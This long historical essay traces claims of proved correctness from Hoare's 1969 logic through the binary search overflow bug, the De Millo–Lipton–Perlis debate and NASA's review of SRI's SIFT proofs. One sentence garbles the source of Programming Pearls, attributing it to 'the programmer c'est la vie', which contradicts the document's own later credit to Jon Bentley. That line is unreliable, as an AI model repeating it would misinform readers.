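# Claims of Provable Safety: How They Were Made, Trusted and Disputed, from Early Program Proofs to AI Systems

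## What a proof about a computer system says, and what it leaves out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of a system satisfies a stated property. Researchers began publishing such proofs for small programs in the late 1960s. Since then, engineers, companies and governments have used "proved correct", "proved secure" or "provably safe" to describe flight computers, microprocessors, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and, more recently, AI systems. Customers relied on these claims when buying equipment, and regulators had to decide what to accept as proof. People have often disagreed about what the claims meant even when they agreed about the mathematics.

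A proof about a computer system always shows that, under certain assumptions, a model satisfies a specification. The *specification* states precisely what the system should do. The *model* is a mathematical description of the program and as much of the machine and its surroundings as the proof needs. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Tony Hoare, 1969) wrote this compactly as P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P states the assumptions and R the specification. Hoare's notation applies only if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever, or that the machine halts midway, satisfies any P{Q}R.

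### One small program

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by halving. It compares the target with the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. For a list of n items, numbered from 0:

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if the item at mid is the target:    answer mid and stop
    if the item at mid is too small:     low = mid + 1
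    if the item at mid is too large:     high = mid - 1
answer "not found"
```

The proof assumes that the list is sorted. *Programming Pearls*, a set of worked answers to a textbook chapter by the programmer c'est la vie, gives the specification in two parts. If the answer is a position, the target is at that position, and if the answer is "not found", the target is nowhere in the list.

A proof first shows that, at the beginning of every round, if the target is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true in the first round because low and high are the two ends of the list. Each round keeps it true because the list is sorted, so everything to the left of a too-small item is also too small, and likewise everything to the right of a too-large item is too large. Each round also shrinks the range, so the loop must end, and if it ends because low has passed high, the target is not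 in the list. One step uses only arithmetic to show that mid lies between low and high. If low ≤ high, then 2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high, and halving gives low ≤ mid ≤ high.

The binary search in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had first appeared in December 1983, with a correctness argument, in a magazine column headed "Writing Correct Programs". Bentley had also tested the program. Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug. As a new doctoral student, Bloch had heard Bentley lecture on binary search, and he later wrote the version in Java's standard library. That version had the same bug, which was there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

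The fault is in the line that computes mid. On a 32-bit machine, an ordinary signed integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000. Both are within the limit, and so is their midpoint, 1,750,000,000. But the program first adds the two, and the sum, 3,500,000,000, is over the limit. The arithmetic wraps around, in effect subtracting 2³², and gives −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and no list has an item at that position.

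A report in Java's bug database, now kept by OpenJDK (2004), gives an example. The reporter made an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except for a 1 at the end, and used binary search to find the 1. Each comparison moves the search to the right, and the first five midpoints are correct. By the sixth, low has reached 1,065,625,000 and high is still 1,099,999,999. Their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps to −2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is −1,064,671,149, the array index in the reporter's error message.

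So the proof was sound for mathematical integers, which have no largest member, but its one arithmetical step was false for machine integers. Hoare anticipated this problem in a 1969 paper. He listed three ways a computer might handle a result too big to store, each giving a different outcome for the same two numbers, and noted that a proof might need to state which one it relied on.

| Arithmetic | low + high | mid | What the search does |
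|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded integers | 3,500,000,000 | 1,750,000,000 | Carries on correctly |
| Strict: an overflowing sum has no result | none | none | Never completes |
| Firm boundary: the sum stops at the maximum | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 | Steps back outside the range and, if the target lies between low and high, loops forever |
| Wraparound, on a signed 32-bit machine | −794,967,296 | −397,483,648 | Crashes in Java; unpredictable in C |

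On a strict reading of Hoare's proviso, the Java version arguably never broke its specification, because it crashed before it could return a wrong answer, but the crash still stopped the user's program.

There are two ways to repair this. One is to keep the program and add the assumption that the list has at most 1,073,741,824 items, since then the sum always fits. This follows Hoare's advice that any machine-dependent axiom be "explicitly quoted as one of the preconditions of successful use". The other is to change the program so that mid is low + (high − low) / 2, which never computes a number larger than high. Bloch's first fix for the C language relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. Antoine Trux, a Nokia engineer, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the fix in 2008.

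Bentley's first exercise after the proof warned that it was "still unfinished by some standards" and invited the reader to prove the program free of run-time errors, including "word overflow". Bertrand Meyer, who retold the story on the Communications of the ACM blog, calls the words prescient. But the warning was in an exercise, and for the next twenty years people repeated the claim that Bentley's binary search had a proof without repeating the warning.

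### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on some chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can miss errors on other inputs. In *Let's Prove Leftpad*, Hillel Wayne gives the example of an addition function that is wrong for exactly one pair of 16-bit numbers; it would take about 500 million random tests to have a one-in-ten chance of hitting that pair. A proof covers "all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions", in the words of Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

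Unlike a proof, a test runs the real program on a real machine, so it includes the compiler, the processor and the size of an integer whether or not anybody thought of them. The OpenJDK reporter's test program, only a few lines long, found the bug that the proof had missed. Bentley's tests had not found it, because an array of a billion items was inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested as well as proved correct, but added that testing every input is seldom feasible. Donald Knuth had made the same point about proofs in a joking warning, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it", which Plant repeats in *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad*.

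### Who checks the proof, and what nobody proved

Human readers checked Bentley's argument, as they check most mathematics. A *machine-checked proof* is instead written in a formal language, and a program checks every step. People write and check such proofs with a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL. Most of a proof assistant's software searches for proofs and fills in tedious steps. Nobody has to trust that software, because a small part called the *kernel* checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

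Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) divides the problem of believing such a proof into two questions. The first is whether it proves a theorem, meaning that each step follows by the rules of the logic. A machine can settle this, and a sceptic can confirm the result with a second, independent checker. The second is what theorem it proves, which no machine can settle because it requires comparing a formal statement with a person's informal idea. For example, a kernel will correctly accept the binary search proof above if low and high are declared as unbounded integers. The theorem is true, but it describes a machine that can hold integers of any size, which no real computer can do.

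The Lean Language Reference makes the same distinction in *Validating a Lean Proof*, which describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest is for proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat, and it uses a separate tool to compare the proved statement with a copy kept in a trusted file. The manual lists what must still be trusted even after this check: the logic, the kernel's implementation of it, the comparison tool, the sealed environment in which that tool runs, and the absence of human error in the trusted copy of the statement.

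The *trusted base* of a claim is everything that has to work for the claim to hold but that nobody has proved. For a machine-checked binary search, it includes the kernel, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor and memory. Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of it. Hoare looked forward to proofs of the compiler and the hardware circuits, after which confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

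The *verification boundary* separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts it does not. Binary search, for example, gets its list from a larger program. If that list is not sorted, the answer may be wrong even though the proof is still valid. In *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, an account of work at the verification company Galois, Mike Dodds (2022) calls the specifications at this boundary the riskiest elements of a proof. They record assumptions about how the verified code's surroundings will behave, and those surroundings are usually unverified.

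Which parts of a system are proved and which are assumed depends largely on cost. Galois spent about nine person-months of expert work verifying two cryptographic algorithms in an Amazon library, and Dodds recommends spending such effort only on the most critical parts. Some projects publish their assumptions. For seL4, the core of an operating system, Klein (2009) listed the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware as assumptions, then wrote "we prove everything else". These assumptions can change. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processor types, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

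### Five places where a claim can fail

A *wrong specification* is one that a program can satisfy without doing what people wanted. If the specification for binary search lacked its second half, the part about "not found", a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. Luke Plant found a less contrived case in leftpad, a function that pads text on the left to a given width. Wayne had collected versions of it with formal proofs. Plant asked several of them to pad a single treble clef symbol to a width of ten, which should take nine hyphens. The Haskell and Lean versions added nine, but the Java version added eight, because Java stores that symbol as two units and counts both. Each program met its own specification, but the specifications relied on the length of a text, which the languages measure differently. Cryptographers have met the same problem in more serious code. Symbolic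 Software (2026) reported an error in the specification for part of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen.

Binary search is the standard example of a *model gap*, where the model differs from the real machine, as it did there, or from the world around it. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) recounts how an American early-warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack in 1960. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant for that system to have been proven correct. The proof would probably have meant very little that night unless the model had included the moon. Pollack grants the general point that nobody can ever model the world completely.

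Some cases fit under more than one heading. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, lists the binary search bug under wrong properties but concedes that it could also be called a false assumption about integers. The label matters less than the remedy, which here was to describe the machine's arithmetic accurately.

A *faulty checker* accepts an invalid proof. In a proof assistant, the cause would be a *soundness bug*, which lets the checker accept a proof of something false. Wayne thinks this is much rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong, though it has happened. Human readers check proofs on paper, and they accept invalid ones more often than proof assistants do.

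An *uncovered part* is a piece of the system outside the verification boundary that fails on its own. Examples are the caller that passes an unsorted list and an unverified library that the verified code depends on. The proof is still correct in such cases, which is why the arguments afterwards are so bitter. Dodds has found that a bug in a formally verified system can badly damage trust in verification even when the bug is in a part that nobody verified.

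That damage comes from *overreading*, where the audience thinks a proof shows more than it does. Wayne told Plant that to a specialist, "correct" always means "conforms to a certain specification under certain assumptions". Everybody else takes it to mean that the thing works. "Formally verified" is hardly clearer. In *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Hülsing and Oliveira (2024) distinguish at least three meanings for cryptography: the design is secure, the code follows the design, and the running code does not leak secrets, for instance through how long it takes. A proof of one of these properties is no evidence for the others.

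People can read too much into a proof even when nobody has said anything false. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) argues that customers assume a library is free of bugs when a company advertises it as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published on Cryspen's website, Karthikeyan Bhargavan agreed that one should resist simplifying such guarantees to reach a larger audience. A claim that names its specification is harder to misread. Apple, for example, says its proofs for new encryption code show that the code is faithful to two numbered US government standards, which anyone can look up.

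Judging whether an audience has read too much into a claim takes historical evidence as well as logic. We need to know who was told what, who believed it, and on what grounds. The binary search case is fairly mild. Bentley told readers that the program had a proof, and added in an exercise that the proof was unfinished. Programmers believed the first statement because they had a careful argument by a respected author, some tests, and twenty years in which hardly anyone owned a computer big enough to expose the error. The result was a crash in a library routine. The same questions get harder when the audience is a defence ministry buying a microprocessor or a regulator licensing a reactor, because such an audience can seldom read the proof and has to rely on what the claimant says about it.

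## Errors in published proofs, and the argument that proofs need readers, 1969 to 1979

In 1969, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program with a proof, and other experts were still finding errors in it six years later. The program was an example in his article *Programming by action clusters*, which was about building programs out of small groups of statements. It had to take a text with blanks or new-line characters between the words and set it out in lines, breaking only where the input had a blank or a new line. It also had to fit as much as possible on each line without exceeding a maximum length.

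The program collects the letters of each word in a buffer, because it cannot tell whether a word fits on the current line until it has the whole word. A blank or a new line marks the end of the word, and the program then writes the word out, on the current line if there is room and otherwise on the next. Ralph London, an early advocate of program proving, later published a corrected version with roughly this outline:

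```
while there are more characters:
    read one character
    if it is a blank or a new line:    write out the word in the buffer
    otherwise:                         add the character to the buffer
```

Suppose the text is "prove the program", with nothing after the final m. The program outputs "prove" when it reads the first blank and "the" when it reads the second. It then puts the seven letters of "program" into the buffer and reaches the end of the input. Because it has read no blank after "program", it stops with that word still in the buffer.

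Naur's version had this fault and others. Leavenworth reported an error when reviewing the article. London then corrected one error and wrote a proof for the new version, but the program still lost the last word. In a study of such cases, the appendix to Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976), Susan Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz explained how the proof had missed this. London had proved that the buffer holds only legal parts of words, that the program never reaches outside the buffer unless a word is too long, and that any words it writes are written correctly. These claims were true, but London had not proved that every word of the input appears in the output. A program that wrote nothing would have had the same properties.

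John Goodenough and Gerhart used Naur's program in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) to illustrate how to choose good tests. They found seven errors in it, some minor and some serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a 1985 article by Bertrand Meyer. Besides the lost word, the program had no explicit provision for stopping, and it could put stray blanks or line breaks at the start of the output. Part of Naur's reasoning also assumed a blank or new line before the first word, which the requirements did not guarantee.

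Goodenough and Gerhart blamed Naur's requirements for some of the trouble and carefully rewrote them. Meyer found six faults in the new text that are common in informal specifications. For example, it described the input as a stream of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. It also required correct output up to the point of an error without defining that point. Goodenough and Gerhart's article also needed a published correction, because a reader, H. C. Lauer, noticed slips in one of the program listings.

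### Shallow errors in careful papers

By 1976, Gerhart and Yelowitz had about a dozen cases of mistakes in papers and textbooks that taught careful programming. They wrote that they had come across the mistakes in their normal reading, without searching for them.

Some of the specifications were too weak. Several authors had required only that a sorting program put its output in order, and a program that replaces every number with zero satisfies that. Gerhart had made a similar mistake in a proof about magic squares, which are grids of the numbers from 1 to N² whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. The specification required equal sums but did not require the grid to contain those numbers, so a grid of zeros would satisfy it. A professor had once set students the problem with the same omission, and one of them handed in the grid of zeros.

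Other programs were wrong despite their proofs. Wulf's program for finding prime numbers was supposed to take the smallest number left in a list and strike out its multiples, but one routine returned the position of the smallest number instead of the number itself. At the start that number is 2 and its position is 0, so the program moves through the list in steps of 0 and never advances. Gerhart and Yelowitz had heard that the program contained an error, and they found it by working through the first round by hand.

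They concluded that most of the errors were not deep and that everyday methods would have exposed them. They thought any blame lay with the reviewers and other readers who had missed them. They wanted programmers to keep using proofs, but also to test their programs and have someone independent check the result. They also noted that mathematicians build on theorems other people have already used, while each program proof started from scratch and stood alone.

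### Why people believe theorems

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used that difference to argue against program proving in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, presented at a conference in 1977. A longer and fiercer version with the same title, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), appeared that May in Communications of the ACM, the journal that the Association for Computing Machinery sends to its members. They began with the purpose of verification, which is to make people much more confident that a program works. They argued that mathematicians already know how to become confident about a theorem, and hardly ever do it by checking a chain of formal steps.

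Published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had obtained the American result by a different method.

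In their view, a proof by itself settles little. It is a message to other mathematicians. The author tries it out on a colleague, referees and reviewers read it, and readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. Each of these activities can expose an error. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood the proof. Others then reworked the idea in more familiar terms and found new uses for it, and by the late 1970s graduate students were routinely learning it.

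That November the journal printed eleven letters under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Nine welcomed the article, some with reservations. A business computing manager was glad to learn why there was no need to look for formal proofs of the company's programs. Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, wrote one of the two letters opposing the article. Lamport argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not "to be decided by a general election".

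This remark is about truth, but De Millo and colleagues were asking about belief. A theorem can follow from the axioms even if nobody has good reason to think it does. Lamport's practical proposal was harder to dismiss. The ACM's rules for publishing programs covered indentation, comments and dialects of Fortran, but did not require any argument that the program was correct. Lamport suggested that if the informal standards of mathematicians were good enough, the ACM should hold programmers to them. He also assumed that a program is a mathematical object, which the philosopher James Fetzer would dispute in 1988 for programs running on physical machines.

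### Long proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argued next that program proofs never go through this process because they are too long and too dull. Even a tiny program can need dozens of pages of proof, most of them simple substitutions. Nobody sketches such a proof on a napkin or interrupts a friend to explain it. Since nobody reads it, nobody restates or reuses it, so people can accept it only on faith.

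W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, the other opponent among the letter writers, replied with a story about a colleague who could not work out why a short sorting program always stops. The program goes through 100 numbers comparing neighbours. If two neighbours are in the wrong order, it swaps them and moves back one place; otherwise it moves forward. It finishes when its position, I, reaches 100. The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller in every round. The distance still to go, 100 − I, does not work because the program sometimes moves backwards.

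Maurer left, drove about a mile down the interstate, saw the answer and turned back to tell the colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces U by exactly one. The number to watch is 2U − I + 99:

| What the program does in a round | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
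|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no swap and moves forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swaps and moves back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swaps at the very start, where it cannot move back, and moves forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |

Whenever the program makes a comparison, U is at least 0 and I is at most 99, so the number cannot become negative. Because it also falls in every round, the program must stop.

De Millo and colleagues answered that the story proved their point. Maurer had kept thinking about the problem because it was compact and interesting. They called such things algorithms, and had never denied that people read proofs about them. They asked whether he would have turned the car round for a report-writing program in an accounting package. The history of Naur's program suggests that they were right about this. London, Goodenough, Gerhart and Meyer all studied it closely because it was a neat published puzzle,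 and it still took six years to find seven errors.

### Having a machine check the proof

If people will not read a proof, a machine might check it for them. A proof checker catches invalid steps, although it cannot detect that somebody has proved the wrong thing. The 1977 version was therefore too quick to dismiss the idea in a few lines. It argued that fully automatic proving was out of the question, and that a person guiding the machine would still make mistakes that no community of readers would ever catch.

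In the 1979 version, De Millo and colleagues imagined that an automatic verifier existed after all. A programmer feeds in 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is or what it will do outside its working limits. De Millo and colleagues expected such messages to make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had already written that they had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

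Maurer thought that they had misunderstood what a verifier reports. He argued that the limits of a program are part of what one proves about it, because they are the assumption P in Hoare's P{Q}R. A decent verifier would print the assumptions and the result together. He compared unreadable proofs to the machine code that compilers produce, which programmers had got used to not reading. He also answered their favourite example of hopeless formality, *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead took three enormous volumes to cover elementary arithmetic. Maurer estimated that a computer running a million instructions per second could check all 1,907 pages in under two hours.

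Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia, who sided with De Millo and colleagues, asked who would verify the verifier, and why anyone would believe a verifier's proof of its own correctness. They accepted the point but did not think it made verification meaningless, and they were sensible not to rely on it. The small kernels of later proof assistants reduced the problem, since people can inspect a kernel even when they cannot read the proofs it accepts.

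### Specifications, and programs that change

The two sides came closest to agreeing about specifications. De Millo and colleagues observed that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so at some point somebody has to translate one into the other without a proof. For real systems, there is a lot to translate. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for going uphill and downhill. Joshua Turner, of the insurer Penn Mutual Life, added that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, about as long as the one to be verified and open to the same errors.

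Maurer conceded most of this. Researchers can prove that a program meets its specification, but they cannot prove what the users want, and Maurer admitted that most people in the field, Maurer included, had overlooked the difference until about two years earlier. A verified program might still send a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule that out. But Maurer argued that if there are two sources of error, it is worth removing one of them.

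The value of a proof of correctness depends on how common each kind of error is. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, could not recall an occasion when one would have helped. In Hill's experience, testing found the ordinary bugs, while mistakes in the specification were often expensive because they meant rewriting much of the system. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations whose staff spent 48 percent of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40 percent went on enhancements for users and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures suggest that proofs would not have saved most organisations much money in 1979, but they are little help in judging the value of proofs for a flight computer, where one ordinary bug can be fatal.

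De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs never stop changing. They saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differs by even one line, since a one-line change can wreck a large system. They also did not think one could verify a big program by verifying its parts, because a production system also contains patches, special cases and error messages that no tidy theory covers.

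Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in the article. A careless change can ruin a correct program, but after a careful change most of the old proof still holds, because the unchanged subroutines still meet their specifications. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and changing one part leaves the proofs of the others as they were. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for a fee of about $10,000, but admitted that this made no economic sense. De Millo and colleagues replied only that large programs lack the continuity that would let small proofs add up to big ones. Maurer had the better argument on this point, because whether a proof breaks up into parts depends on how the program is written, and programmers can choose to write it so that it does.

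### Scale and trust, thirty years later

The 1979 article offered a prediction and an explanation, and one has held up better than the other. It predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large enough to do real work. For such a program, it said, the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'".

That prediction was wrong. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) listed proofs of sophisticated hardware components, parts of operating systems, and the CompCert project's optimising C compiler. They compared the prediction to a law published in 1891 by Samuel Langley, an expert on aerodynamics, which would have ruled out aeroplanes. seL4, whose proof dates from 2009, is another counterexample.

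*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) was less wrong about how much work formal proofs take. Asperti and colleagues reported estimates that putting one page of a mathematics textbook into machine-checkable form takes a week's work, or an hour and a half per line. Their examples are also mostly compilers, processors and parts of operating systems. These are much larger than Maurer's sorting program, but fairly precise documents describe what they should do, and those documents do not change every week. None of the examples resembles the railway payroll.

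Mathematicians have meanwhile come to rely more on computers. Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years, the reviewers for the Annals of Mathematics believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales began a project to check it with proof assistants. De Millo and colleagues had assumed that a proof too long and ugly to read would never convince mathematicians, but mathematicians wanted to keep this one even though human reading was not enough to settle whether it was correct.

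The 1979 article's own analogy ended up supporting program verification. De Millo and colleagues said that verifiers compared a program to a theorem and its verification to a proof, whereas they preferred to compare the specification to the theorem and the program to the proof. Asperti and colleagues point out that logicians already had an exact version of this, the Curry–Howard correspondence. A theorem corresponds to a type, which describes what a program takes in and gives back, and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. Checking the proof is then the same as checking the program's type, which compilers do routinely. Rocq and Lean both check proofs this way. Edsger Dijkstra, who had answered the 1977 version in his note EWD638, distrusted analogies more generally. In a 1986 essay that Asperti and colleagues quote, he warned that analogies confuse people faced with something radically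 new.

De Millo and colleagues argued that people come to trust a proof because other people have read, used and repaired it. Asperti and colleagues accept that proving and programming are social activities, but they distinguish two functions of a proof on paper, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A machine can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. If so, a proof that nobody has read can still be worth having, which De Millo and colleagues denied.

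A proof assistant would have caught some of the errors of the 1970s but not all of them. It would have rejected the claim that Wulf's routine returned the smallest number in the list, because the claim was false. The properties that London proved were all true, so a proof assistant would have accepted them even though the program could lose a word. Only a person who asked whether the program wrote out all the words, or who ran it on a text without a final blank, would have found that error.

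So readers still matter, but they need to read the specification, and De Millo and colleagues' doubts apply there with some force. Two of them, De Millo and Lipton, defended the article in 2021 and returned to it in November 2026. A specification is often shorter than a proof, but for a large system it can be long, dull and full of special cases, like the 3,000 pay rates. Naur's requirements amounted to three short rules, yet in 1985 Meyer still found faults in a careful attempt to restate them.

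## The first proofs for government customers: flight control and secure operating systems, 1978 to 1990

NASA and the US Department of Defense were paying for attempts to verify programs large enough to do real work while De Millo and colleagues were arguing that nobody would ever succeed. NASA wanted a computer that could keep an unstable aircraft in the air, and the Department of Defense wanted operating systems that could protect secret information. Both hired SRI International, a research institute in California. Each received proofs about a design, but much weaker evidence that the running program matched it.

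### A flight computer that votes

NASA wanted to save fuel by building aircraft with smaller stability margins, but the crew of such an aircraft cannot fly it by hand if the computer fails. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) described a computer for this kind of aircraft. NASA's target was a chance of failure below one in a billion per hour on a ten-hour flight. Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so SRI proposed to establish it mathematically.

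SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) consisted of several ordinary minicomputers and ran each critical task on at least three of them. A processor that needed a result read all the copies and took the majority value. Processors could read each other's memories but write only to their own, so a broken one could not overwrite another's data. If a processor was repeatedly outvoted, the software gave its tasks to the others.

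Voting does not protect against mistakes in the software, because every processor runs the same programs. SRI knew of no satisfactory way to estimate the probability of such mistakes, so it set out to prove that there were none.

A full description of SIFT would cover many thousands of bits, and nobody could have understood a statement of correctness at that level. SRI therefore planned a chain of models, with a very simple one at the top. The state of the top model is three numbers: how many processors have failed, how many of those failures the system has detected, and how many it has handled by moving work elsewhere. If voting can overrule one bad processor, a state with two failures, one of them handled, is safe, but a state with three failures, one of them handled, is unsafe. Engineers can use the failure rates of the parts to calculate how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state.

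The next model adds the tasks. By 1978 SRI had proved that as long as this model stays in safe states, every working processor gives the correct output for every critical task it runs. The result carries over to a more detailed model if each detailed state can be matched with a state of the simpler model, and every detailed step either corresponds to a step in the simpler model or changes nothing visible there. SRI planned to prove this for two more levels, ending with the Pascal program. Wensley and colleagues wrote that this work remained, and that they had not decided how to deal with the compiler and the hardware.

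### NASA reviews the proof

By 1982 SRI was claiming much more. In a journal article, Michael Melliar-Smith and Richard Schwartz wrote that the proof for safe states was "completed all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". They added that they had not yet proved that SIFT moves work away from failed processors safely and in time.

NASA invited about 20 researchers and system developers to the Georgia Institute of Technology on 7 and 8 July 1983 to examine the work. According to *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985), NASA deliberately chose both advocates and sceptics of verification. De Millo hosted the meeting, and the panel included Lipton, Gerhart, Jon Bentley and J Moore, a leading builder of theorem provers who had worked on the SRI project. SRI sent three people to explain its method and afterwards answered a list of questions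 in writing. The panel members commented anonymously on each one.

The panel had to spend much of the two days finding out what SRI had proved. The answers, including some that SRI supplied afterwards, were roughly these:

| Link in the chain | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| From failure rates to the top-level specification | No connection |
| From the top-level specification down to conditions on the code | Mostly machine-checked, but without clock synchronisation or the reassignment of work |
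| From those conditions to the Pascal program | Proofs for parts of a cleaned-up version, not for the program running on SIFT |
| From Pascal to machine instructions | Assumed |
| Hardware | Assumed |

The third row shows the cause of most of the anger. A reader of the 1982 article would naturally take "the PASCAL program" to mean the program on the machine. SRI had written the program on the machine before the conditions for the code were ready, and then verified parts of a different program. The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading", although in many cases the problem was what SRI had left out.

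SRI had also argued that a user could judge the whole design from its short top-level specification. The panel of experts needed a day and a half to understand the specification. They also found mistakes in three axioms about basic concepts such as sets and sequences. Such mistakes can be serious, because if axioms contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them and a proof checker will accept the proof. One panel member thought the mistakes would matter in a finished verification tool but not in research at this stage.

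SRI replied that NASA had paid it to advance verification, not to prove SIFT. The work had exposed four faults in the design, all in how SIFT handled unusual failures, and SRI could not think of any test that would have revealed them. One reviewer agreed that there was no real alternative to formal verification for systems that had to be so reliable. Another worried that a verified system would encourage people to neglect other precautions, like a shipping line that puts too few lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship.

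The most useful criticism came after the meeting, from SRI itself. The panel had complained that nobody had defined the method precisely, so José Meseguer of SRI wrote out its mathematical basis. When his colleagues compared their proof with it, they found that the top-level specification put no limit on which tasks could run together, which implied that SIFT could run all of them at once. They also noticed that the specification referred to which processors were working, and that nothing in it stopped a program from using this information directly instead of voting. Such a program would satisfy the specification, but no real machine could run it. NASA published both admissions in an appendix.

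The panel mainly demanded that researchers define the status of their work carefully, "clearly indicating what had and had not yet been done". NASA did not issue a list of recommendations. The panel never reached the general question of how much proofs should count in approving a system, because it spent its time establishing the facts about this one.

SRI's public claims about SIFT still varied in strength. In the abstract of *Investigation, Development, and Evaluation of Performance Proving for Fault-tolerant Computers*, its technical report to NASA, SRI said only that it had used its tools "to verify in part" the SIFT computer. But in *Software implemented fault tolerance*, a later account, it wrote that SIFT "met the most stringent reliability requirements of any computer at that time". The proof cannot support that claim, because SRI never connected the proof to the failure rates. SIFT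 was an experimental machine, so the authorities that approve aviation software never had to rule on it.

### A published proof with errors in most of its lemmas

SIFT's processors can vote only if they are working on the same round, so their clocks have to agree to within about 50 millionths of a second. SRI assumed this in the machine-checked proof. It labelled the assumption BR.LEMMA.FOR.LES.TO.PROVE, presumably after Leslie Lamport, and referred readers to a proof on paper by Lamport and Melliar-Smith, which appeared in a leading journal in 1985.

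Keeping clocks synchronized is hard because a faulty clock can show different times to different clocks. *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm* (Rushby and von Henke, 1989) gives an example with two good clocks, A at 2:00 and C at 2:01, and a faulty clock, B, that shows 1:58 to A but 2:03 to C. Compared with A, C is one minute ahead and B appears two minutes behind, so A moves back. Compared with C, A is one minute behind and B appears two minutes ahead, so C moves forward, and the two good clocks end up further apart.

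In one of Lamport and Melliar-Smith's solutions, each processor measures how far every other clock is from its own, replaces any difference above a cutoff Δ with zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. Let δ be the largest permitted gap between two nonfaulty clocks and ε the largest error in reading a clock. Suppose there are n clocks, m of them faulty, and that all the processors adjust their clocks at the same instant.

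Two good processors can disagree about a good clock by at most 2ε, and about a faulty one by at most δ + 2Δ. After averaging, the gap between them is therefore at most ((n − m) × 2ε + m × (δ + 2Δ)) / n. It has to be no larger than δ, which gives

δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ / (n − m).

The cutoff must not exclude good clocks, so Δ has to be at least δ + ε. Putting that value into the inequality and rearranging gives

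(n − 3m) × δ ≥ 2nε.

The right-hand side is positive, so n must be greater than 3m. A system therefore needs four clocks to tolerate one faulty one, and the other three can then stay within 8ε of each other at best.

This sketch ignores that clocks drift and that processors do not all adjust at once. The full proof has to deal with both, and the errors were in the parts that do. John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke, who also worked at SRI, wanted to build a system using the algorithm. According to their *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (1993), they studied the published proof for several days but could not convince themselves of all the details. In 1988 they began checking it by machine. The first version took a little over a month of one person's time, and they found flaws in the main argument and in four of its five lemmas.

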